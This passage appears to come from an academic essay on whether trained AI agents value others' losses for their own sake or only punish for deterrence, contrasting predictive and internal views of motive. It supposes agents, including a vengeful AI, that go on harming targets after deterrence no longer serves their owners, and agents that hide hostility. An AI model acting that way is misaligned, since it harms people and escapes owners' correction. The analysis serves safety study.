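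Agents that train together partly satisfy the visibility condition, because each adapts to how the others behave. But they adapt to the fines, not to the preference behind them, so a fixed rule like the one in amTFT deters them as well as a taste for harm does. Commitment therefore explains why training might produce an agent that punishes even when it no longer benefits from doing so, but doesn't by itself explain why the agent would value the target's loss. That requires a further reason, such as the suggestion by Macé and colleagues that the taste is simpler to learn.

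### Is spite that deters a means or an end?

One might object that spite isn't really spite if it serves as a commitment device, because something useful for deterrence sounds like a means to an end.

Whether behavior can identify motive depends on separating why training selected a disposition from what the agent now pursues. *Normative Feeling* (2024) describes anger and guilt as commitment devices that must have brought material gains, or they would not have evolved. People need not have those gains in mind, just as they need not when they have a taste for hidden punishment. Training may likewise favor a taste for harm because it deters, even though the agent wants only the target's loss.

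Deterrence and a taste for harm are easier to tell apart when each motive belongs to a different party. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people choosing between a morally constrained AI and an unconstrained one, where the choice is visible to others and commits the user to a way of acting. Someone who wants to deter thieves could likewise choose a vengeful AI, which would itself want thieves to suffer. If punishment stopped deterring theft, the owner would have a reason to replace the AI, but the AI would have no reason to stop punishing.

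A single agent could also adopt a vengeful attitude deliberately. If it can drop the attitude when punishment no longer benefits it, it still has a deterrence motive, and rivals who understand this have less to fear. If it can't, the threat is credible, and the agent will keep harming others even when it has nothing left to gain. Deterrence was its reason for adopting the attitude but no longer guides its actions. The change could also happen gradually in training, if an agent first learns to fine others because fines prevent losses and later comes to value its targets' losses for their own sake.

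An effective commitment therefore fails the indifference test by design, as amTFT would. A developer who trained an agent for credible deterrence should expect this result. The sensible purpose of the training does not show that the result is harmless, because the agent may apply the same disposition where it deters no one.

### Two views of what a motive is

Whether a commitment-trained agent "really" wants harm depends partly on what a motive is. On a predictive view, a motive is whatever best predicts behavior in new settings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking this view. A bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps to predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever happens in their heads. On this view, an agent has a taste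 for harm if that description correctly predicts that it will pay for hidden fines, or for fines against players who can't change. It doesn't matter why training selected the taste.

This view makes motive testable by experiment and focuses on what matters most to anyone who has to deal with the agent. But past behavior doesn't always predict what an agent will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far but lead to opposite choices. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, its preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other cases, past behavior does rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues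 also prove that no one can determine from behavior alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be, and a claim that an agent intends harm depends on that belief.

The alternative is to treat a motive as an internal fact for which behavior is only evidence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes imitating an agent, which doesn't require the inferred preferences to match its true intentions, from understanding what motivates it, for which the match is crucial. In a trained network, the relevant fact might be that a representation of the target's loss causes the agent to fire. A researcher could alter that representation while leaving the expected effect on later violations unchanged, and see whether the firing stops.

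The internal view explains how two agents could behave alike for different reasons, and why an agent that hides its hostility is still hostile. Its weakness is that a network may not represent motives in any distinct form. An agent that fires after another player strips a patch may have learned hundreds of small associations between scenes and actions, none of which represents a loss or a future benefit. On the internal view, that agent would have no motive to identify, even though the description "it punishes violators" would still predict much of what it does.

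The two views disagree less in practice than this suggests. Suppose one agent values violators' losses, another follows a rule to fire at violators, and both give the same results on all four tests. If the agents then behave differently when the beam is harmless, defenders of the predictive view can say that their motives differed all along and that the earlier tests left out the setting that shows it.

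A real disagreement remains only if two agents would act identically in every possible setting, and so have the same motive on the predictive view. Further training changes a network's internal connections, and two networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. If one produces its fines by representing the target's loss and the other by recognizing a violation, the same training could make the first crueler and the second only stricter. The internal difference could therefore matter to a developer who plans to keep training an agent, even if no current behavioral test would reveal it.
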